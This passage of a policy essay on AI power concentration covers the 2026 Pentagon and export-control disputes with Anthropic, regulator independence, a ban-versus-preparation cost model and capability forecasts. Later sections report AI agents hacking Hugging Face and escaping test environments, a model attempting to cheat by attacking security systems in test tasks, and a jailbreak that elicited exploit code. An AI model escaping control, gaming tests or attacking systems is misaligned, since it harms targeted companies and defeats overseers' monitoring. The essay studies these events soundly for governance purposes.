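Two disputes involving Anthropic in 2026 show how the American government uses this kind of discretion. In both, officials relied on laws that Congress had not written with AI models in mind.

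### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting.

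That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was written without AI's capabilities in mind. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

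Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments like the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within about a week the Treasury had removed Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended it and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had prohibited a model that its staff wanted to use.

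The government had a serious argument. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and people who worry about companies becoming more powerful than states should not want military operations to need a supplier's approval. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its two restrictions.

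Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 26 March Lin (2026), the federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the actions challenged in her court, but noted that the Pentagon could still switch to other AI suppliers. On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law in that case, a 2010 procurement statute, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. Anthropic showed that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon typed. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

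The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied the company a fair process before acting, and exceeded the statute, which did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Four weeks later, the Pentagon won a case in Washington over a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling leaves in place restrictions on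 the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

Both rulings can stand because they concern "distinct agency actions," as the government put it in a filing quoted by MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the courts differed over how closely to question an official who invokes national security. The San Francisco court examined the Pentagon's evidence, most of it in a four-page memorandum, and found it inadequate. The Washington court held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

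The Washington ruling may not last. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their decision when Congress's words supported a different reading. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

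The dispute shows that a president can cut a leading AI company off from most of the federal government in days. The company had much less leverage. Its restrictions were only written terms, so it could refuse a contract but could not stop a forbidden use. It still had something the government wanted. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

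This case is weak evidence about a company with a large lead. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. If no other company's model had been good enough, the threat to replace Anthropic's would have meant little. A company that ran the model in its own data centres could also have switched it off. The case also does not prove that the Pentagon intended to spy on Americans, since the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses.

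The case also shows a drawback of buying from several suppliers, which Davidson and colleagues recommend as a protection against hidden loyalties. The more suppliers a government has, the less it matters if one refuses to take part in something dangerous. Refusal works only if every supplier refuses, whether by law or by choice.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company by letter not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that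 the letter also threatened prosecution. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. His letter covered every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to chip exporters, but about particular customers in China.

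Its legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces it to a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep exports from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

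The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case it also produced code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. If so, the order did little to keep the capability from foreign spies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, according to S&P Global (2026). The two accounts are difficult to judge between without the government's tests.

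Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

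By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Asking for better security tests is reasonable, but a government could use the same process to ask for a model that favoured its own politicians, and the public might not find out.

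The state had considerable leverage over Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), investors valued the company at more than $900 billion and it had recently filed to sell shares to the public, yet it complied the same day. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme. That threat makes the scheme close to a licensing system, but Congress has not written its rules or given companies a right of appeal.

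Anthropic had some leverage. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were those that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which suggests that officials did not want to do without it for long. Foreign customers had no leverage. A Canadian hospital could lose its AI because of an American order about a model's hacking skills, and neither the hospital nor the Canadian government had a say in the order.

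The order restricted foreigners' access, so Anthropic's American employees could keep using models that its customers had lost. For 18 days the order therefore concentrated access to the strongest models, and the episode does not show that the government could stop a company from building up a private lead. Just Security reports speculation that the government was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute, but the episode does not prove this. The department lifted the controls after a technical fix, which fits a real security concern, but officials looking for concessions might have done the same.

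### Whether a regulator can be independent

One obvious remedy is to give such decisions to neutral experts whom the president cannot fire for an unwelcome answer. The Supreme Court made this much harder on 29 June, the day before Lutnick lifted the controls. Trump had removed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, though the law creating the commission allowed a president to remove its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Slaughter was given no such reason, and that the Court ruled her dismissal lawful by six votes to three.

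According to Schonfeld's *Supreme Court strengthens Trump's firing power at independent agencies* (2026), the decision overturned a 1935 precedent and could affect about two dozen agencies. The Court made an exception for governors of the Federal Reserve, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026). An AI commission would be much more like the Federal Trade Commission than a central bank, so it probably could not rely on that exception.

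Supporters of the ruling can argue that an elected official should answer for what regulators do. This concern is reasonable for AI too, because an agency that answered to nobody and could switch off any model would itself have too much power. But making the agency answer to the president offers little protection if the president is the person it most needs to watch.

The ruling weakens the case for neutral capacity inside the federal government, which is central to anticipatory governance. Congress can still give an agency a permanent legal basis, a budget and well-paid experts, but it can no longer count on protecting the agency's leaders from dismissal. The American centre that tests frontier models is part of the Commerce Department, so Lutnick both oversees the testers and signs the orders. Establishing the centre in law, as Winter and Bullock propose, would help it survive but not make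 it independent.

Congress could place some of the capacity to oversee AI outside the president's control. It could hire its own technical staff, send companies' confidential reports to members of both parties and let accredited outside auditors test the same models the government tests. State regulators also don't answer to the president, which is a reason to be wary of a federal law that blocks state rules. The Supreme Court's ruling does not apply to regulators in Europe or Britain, although American companies might withhold information from them.

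### Ways to limit the regulator

Courts can stop an unlawful order, but they are slow. After Anthropic sued, the San Francisco court took 17 days to block the Pentagon's actions temporarily and more than five months to reach a judgment. The Washington court refused to suspend the other designation in April, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a war. A short order may end before a judge decides whether it was lawful. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June letter, and the restrictions ended within weeks.

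Courts also can't act until someone brings a case. A company that loses a contract has a reason to sue, but one that receives a secret exemption does not, so courts are more useful against punishment than against favouritism. A law could help by requiring every exemption to be published and letting competitors or citizens challenge it.

Legislatures can ask questions that no company wants to raise. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter sent six days after the June order, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 law. But they had to ask after the order was issued, and a majority loyal to the president may not ask at all.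 Notice to Congress can also become a formality. Hegseth told the relevant committees about the Pentagon's designation, as the law requires, but did not say in his letters what milder measures he had considered.

A sunset clause makes an emergency order expire unless somebody else renews it, which puts the burden on the official who wants to keep the power. If the June order had needed a vote in Congress or a judge's approval to last beyond 14 days, it would have ended on 26 June. A sunset clause is less suitable for a ban on superintelligence, since a developer could prepare in secret and wait for the ban to expire. A better rule might make enforcement powers and exemptions expire regularly while the ban stayed in force.

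Requiring several agencies to agree is another safeguard. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but Kessler said the June letter did not need their approval. If each of three agencies had an independent 30% chance of approving an abusive order, all three would approve it only 2.7% of the time. Agencies within the executive are hard to keep independent after the Supreme Court's ruling, because a president can replace any agency head who refuses. The third signature would protect people better if it came from a court or a committee that included the opposition.

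A government cannot dismiss international inspectors and appoint loyal replacements. It can expel them, but other countries will notice. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, so other countries had almost four years' warning and still failed to prevent the test. With AI they might have much less time. Foreign inspectors would be good at finding a secret state project, but they would have little reason to care whether a government was using permitted AI against its own citizens. Domestic courts and legislators would still have to guard against that.

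### Observations that would favour each side

The case for prohibition would be much stronger if the United States and China let each other's inspectors into their military data centres. Each government could test the inspections by hiding a few small clusters of chips and counting how many the other found. If inspectors regularly found clusters of 1,000 chips within months, a secret project would be much less likely to defeat a ban. A draft treaty or national law that exempted armed forces would strengthen the case against prohibition, because it would leave the strongest AI to the people who already command soldiers.

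Those who favor a stronger regulator should want Congress to replace orders like the one in June with published criteria, equal treatment and a right of appeal. If the regulator blocked a model from a company friendly to the president, or cleared one from a critic, that would be good evidence of its independence. If approvals instead depended on political support, or every supplier accepted the Pentagon's terms after seeing what happened to Anthropic, the objection to strong regulators would look right. A ruling against the Pentagon by the full Washington court would be evidence that the courts can act as a safeguard, though it would come at least nine months after the designation.

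If the leading AI companies stay within a few months of one another even as AI takes over most of their research, an unrestricted race is less likely to produce a single winner, and new enforcement powers may not be worth the danger. If one company or government starts to pull far ahead, leaving the race unrestricted will look riskier than creating those powers.

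## Whether warning would come in time to act

A government can safely wait to see whether one company or country pulls ahead only if it would notice in time and could still respond. Supporters of preparation think both are likely enough to justify waiting, and Winter and Bullock's strategy of radical optionality depends on that judgment. Supporters of a ban fear that the danger will become obvious only after power is irreversibly locked in. That would be an extreme case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's harms are hard to foresee until it is too entrenched to control easily.

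### A model of acting now or preparing

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the warning. Suppose there is a probability *p* that AI really is on course to cause an enormous loss *L*, such as permanent rule by a small group. A ban costs *C* and prevents the loss with probability *e*. A government that imposes the ban now pays for it whether or not the danger is real, and still suffers the loss if the danger is real and the ban fails. Its expected cost is

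*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*.

A government that prepares instead spends a smaller amount *K* on inspectors, tests and legal powers. If the danger is real, a usable warning arrives with probability *q*, and the government then imposes the same ban. Without a warning it suffers the full loss. Its expected cost is

*K* + *p*[*q*(*C* + (1 − *e*)*L*) + (1 − *q*)*L*].

Take *C* = 10, *L* = 1,000, *p* = 0.05 and *K* = 1, in any unit. If a ban always works, acting now costs 10 and preparing costs 51 − 49.5*q*, so preparing is better only if *q* exceeds about 0.83. If a ban works 60% of the time, acting now costs 30 and preparing costs 51 − 29.5*q*, and *q* must exceed about 0.71. In general, preparing is better when

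*q* > (*peL* + *K* − *C*) / (*p*(*eL* − *C*)),

provided that *eL* is larger than *C*. The table gives the chance of warning that preparation needs, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Chance that the danger is real | If a ban always works | If a ban works 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | None needed |
| 2% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Two people can therefore agree about the chance of a warning and still disagree about policy if one thinks the danger is 1% likely and the other thinks it is 10% likely. The required chances in the lower rows are also harder to reach than they look, because a warning is usable only if evidence appears, somebody recognises it, an institution has the power to respond, and its leaders are willing to use that power. If each step has a 90% chance of following from the one before, *q* is only about 0.66.

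The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. One is that a ban might itself concentrate power. If it had a 1% chance of causing a loss as bad as the one it was meant to prevent, its effective cost would double from 10 to 20. The required chance of warning would then fall from 0.83 to 0.63, or from 0.71 to 0.38 for the less reliable ban. False alarms matter less, since a 10% chance of imposing the ban needlessly would raise the required chance only from 0.83 to 0.85.

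The model also assumes that a later ban works as well as an early one. Preparation could make it work better, because inspectors would already be in place. If a ban works 60% of the time now but would work 90% of the time after preparation, preparing is the better choice with only a 47% chance of warning. But delay could also make a ban harder to enforce, as training became cheaper and more ministries came to depend on AI models. If a later ban worked only 30% of the time, acting now would be better even if a warning were certain. A government can also combine the two approaches by banning some activities now and preparing to regulate the rest.

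### How fast models are improving

Recent progress on some tests has been fast enough to surprise an institution that checks once a year. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model.

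That score came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test. This harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a different setup, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher number. The November figures in the table come from two Mowshowitz articles, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

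| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect result to OpenAI's setup. This is a fair complaint about a comparison between models, but the higher score is more useful to a government looking for danger, because anyone who wanted to misuse a model would use the best setup available. An inspector who ran only the standard test in September would have underestimated the system by 37 percentage points. However, the test measures puzzle-solving, and no score on it would show whether a model could help someone run a ministry or plan a coup.

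The evaluation organisation METR uses a measure closer to real work. It records how long people need for each task and then finds the longest tasks that models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of those tasks had been doubling every four months, or increasing eightfold each year. Models did much worse when the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

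This weakness could slow the automation of research, since choosing what to study next depends largely on judgement. But it does little to help someone who needs a warning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

The most dramatic sign of acceleration is a sudden change in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Cotra and Denain found has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026. A LessWrong commenter offers a less alarming explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). They suggest that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived together. If so, the rapid fall should end once those delayed gains run out.

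Broader measures somewhat support the calmer reading. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that two indexes of general capability do not show the same break in trend. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use several tokens of output, so better prediction of single tokens may not lead directly to better work. The loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved suddenly in 2026, but they cannot yet show whether the faster pace will last.

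### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The most important warning sign for concentrated power is AI accelerating AI research, because that is when a short lead is most likely to become decisive. Anthropic let METR investigate this acceleration inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding, which is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

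Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, and Anthropic and OpenAI each decided what the public could know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even with full access, researchers at METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about what the evidence meant. OpenAI, by contrast, published its loss data, which Pachocki acknowledges gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

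Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this danger. The company would reach it if progress were twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if automation were a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's report shows that the company has already reached it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

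A plausible rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to benefit from reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. The likely cause was reasoning training, and Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. If reasoning training explains Anthropic's result, each company has had one jump and neither is in a self-reinforcing loop.

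Google DeepMind's evidence is also mixed. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). In November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The situation may have changed in those few weeks, or he may have used the term loosely. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements.

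A twofold acceleration would not by itself let one company overpower everyone else. But well-informed people still disagree about whether Anthropic has passed the threshold it chose in advance, which is a bad sign for anyone relying on a clear warning.

### How much time forecasters expect

On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

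The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

One key question is how far success in mathematics carries over to other work. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of times and learn from each attempt. Nobody can check a research strategy or a military plan as easily, and METR's results on judgement suggest the difference is real. But much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments whose results a computer can score.

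Patel's forecast leaves a government perhaps two years to prepare. Erdil's median leaves more than thirteen, long enough to build almost any institution, but Erdil also gives a one-in-five chance that the wait will be about as short as Patel expects. A government could not undo the early outcome, so it can't plan only for the median.

### How long institutions take to build

Recent laws and agencies give a rough idea of what a government can do in two years.

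| Institution or power | Start | Ready | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's institute for testing AI | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | Institute launched, November 2023 | 7 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | In force, January 2027 | 22 |
| California's frontier AI law | First bill (SB 1047), February 2024 | Successor (SB 53) in force, January 2026 | 23 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | American proposal, December 1953 | Statute in force, July 1957 | 43 |
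| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | Powers in force, August 2026 | 64 |

Britain showed that a government can hire expert testers within months, but its institute began without legal power to demand a model or stop its release. Binding rules took about two years in the American states and much longer in the EU, although the EU was regulating many other uses of AI in the same law and added rules for general-purpose models only during negotiations. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 45-fold in the 22 months that New York needed.

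An international ban would need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which took more than three and a half years to set up and did not begin with the power to inspect every country. This is a problem for supporters of a ban as well as supporters of preparation. A government that decided to act now would still have to wait for a working ban, so the model's first option is in effect to start setting one up early.

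Suppose the institutions needed to act on a warning would not be ready until 2029. If the danger arrived with the intelligence explosion, Erdil's estimate would imply a 20% chance that the institutions would be too late. Then *q* could be at most about 0.8, just below the 0.83 that preparation needs in the first example, even if everybody recognised the warning and wanted to act. The ceiling could be higher, because an intelligence explosion does not itself amount to lock-in, or lower, because an early explosion may be the most dangerous kind.

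Governments can also use powers they already have. The June export-control order came only three days after Anthropic released the models it covered, although the order's legal basis was doubtful. If legislators passed a law in advance that took effect at a threshold, officials could act just as quickly and with clearer authority.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Governments and companies also received real warnings during the year. In the incident OpenAI disclosed in July, its agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also got out of test environments.

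People noticed, and some of them acted quickly. OpenAI restricted the research computers on which its models could run code, and employees of several laboratories published their letter on slowing AI within a week. Governments took longer. The voluntary White House accord came seventy days after OpenAI's disclosure. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission had held its new enforcement powers since August, so the delay was the time it took to decide to use them.

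Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the incident. Its customers were therefore better protected from the model than its internal research systems, which are the hardest part of the company for outsiders to see.

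OpenAI has since required much broader monitoring. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and they are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes. The monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is a serious investment in safety, but a less careful rival could avoid the overhead.

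These warnings were unusually clear because the agents attacked companies that could complain. An attempt to concentrate power might be harder to detect. If a minister told obedient AI systems to collect evidence against opponents, a monitor that searched for unauthorised actions would find none, because the minister had authorised them all. A good response to escaped agents is therefore only weak evidence that anyone would notice a seizure of power. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to notice, since it might not involve any incident.

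### What OpenAI did at its own threshold

In August OpenAI had to apply a limit it had written for itself. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

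On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it also told the American government. Supporters of conditional limits want this kind of prompt response to uncertain evidence.

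OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run. The company linked these steps to the July incident and Astra, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes it as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. It also declared its safeguards good enough for release, with tighter limits on access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

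The safeguards had improved substantially. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve forbidden requests, leaving other filters to catch them. Its perfect score in the second test is also less reassuring if models are learning to recognise tests, as Pachocki expects.

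The larger weakness is that OpenAI itself set the threshold, measured the model and judged the safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework v2* promises that the company will not deploy very capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the company decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that 2025 version, noted that the framework did not yet specify how the company would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore had to work out the conditions for continuing after it had reached the threshold, when it had already spent heavily on the model. It is now revising the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version could well be stricter, but it will not really bind OpenAI if the company can rewrite a limit when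 it reaches it.

**The Preparedness team.** On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. The next day an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier story and gave the departure of Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness as the only change. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report and that both accounts have senior staff in charge of separate subjects. The evidence shows that the head of preparedness left within weeks of OpenAI's most serious known security incident, but it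 does not support the claim that OpenAI dissolved the team.

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is more relevant to concentrated power than its threshold for hacking, but it may be less useful as a warning. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the threshold because one way of reaching its Critical level requires progress to run at five times its normal speed for several months. Seven months at that speed would equal almost three years of ordinary progress, so a company could gain a very large lead before reaching the threshold. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration, which would give an earlier warning.

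The same critique proposes stopping when models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. This limit would be easier to check than a vague acceleration, and the company would no longer be judging itself. But testers would need many two-month tasks and people willing to do them for comparison, so they would have to start well before any model neared the limit.
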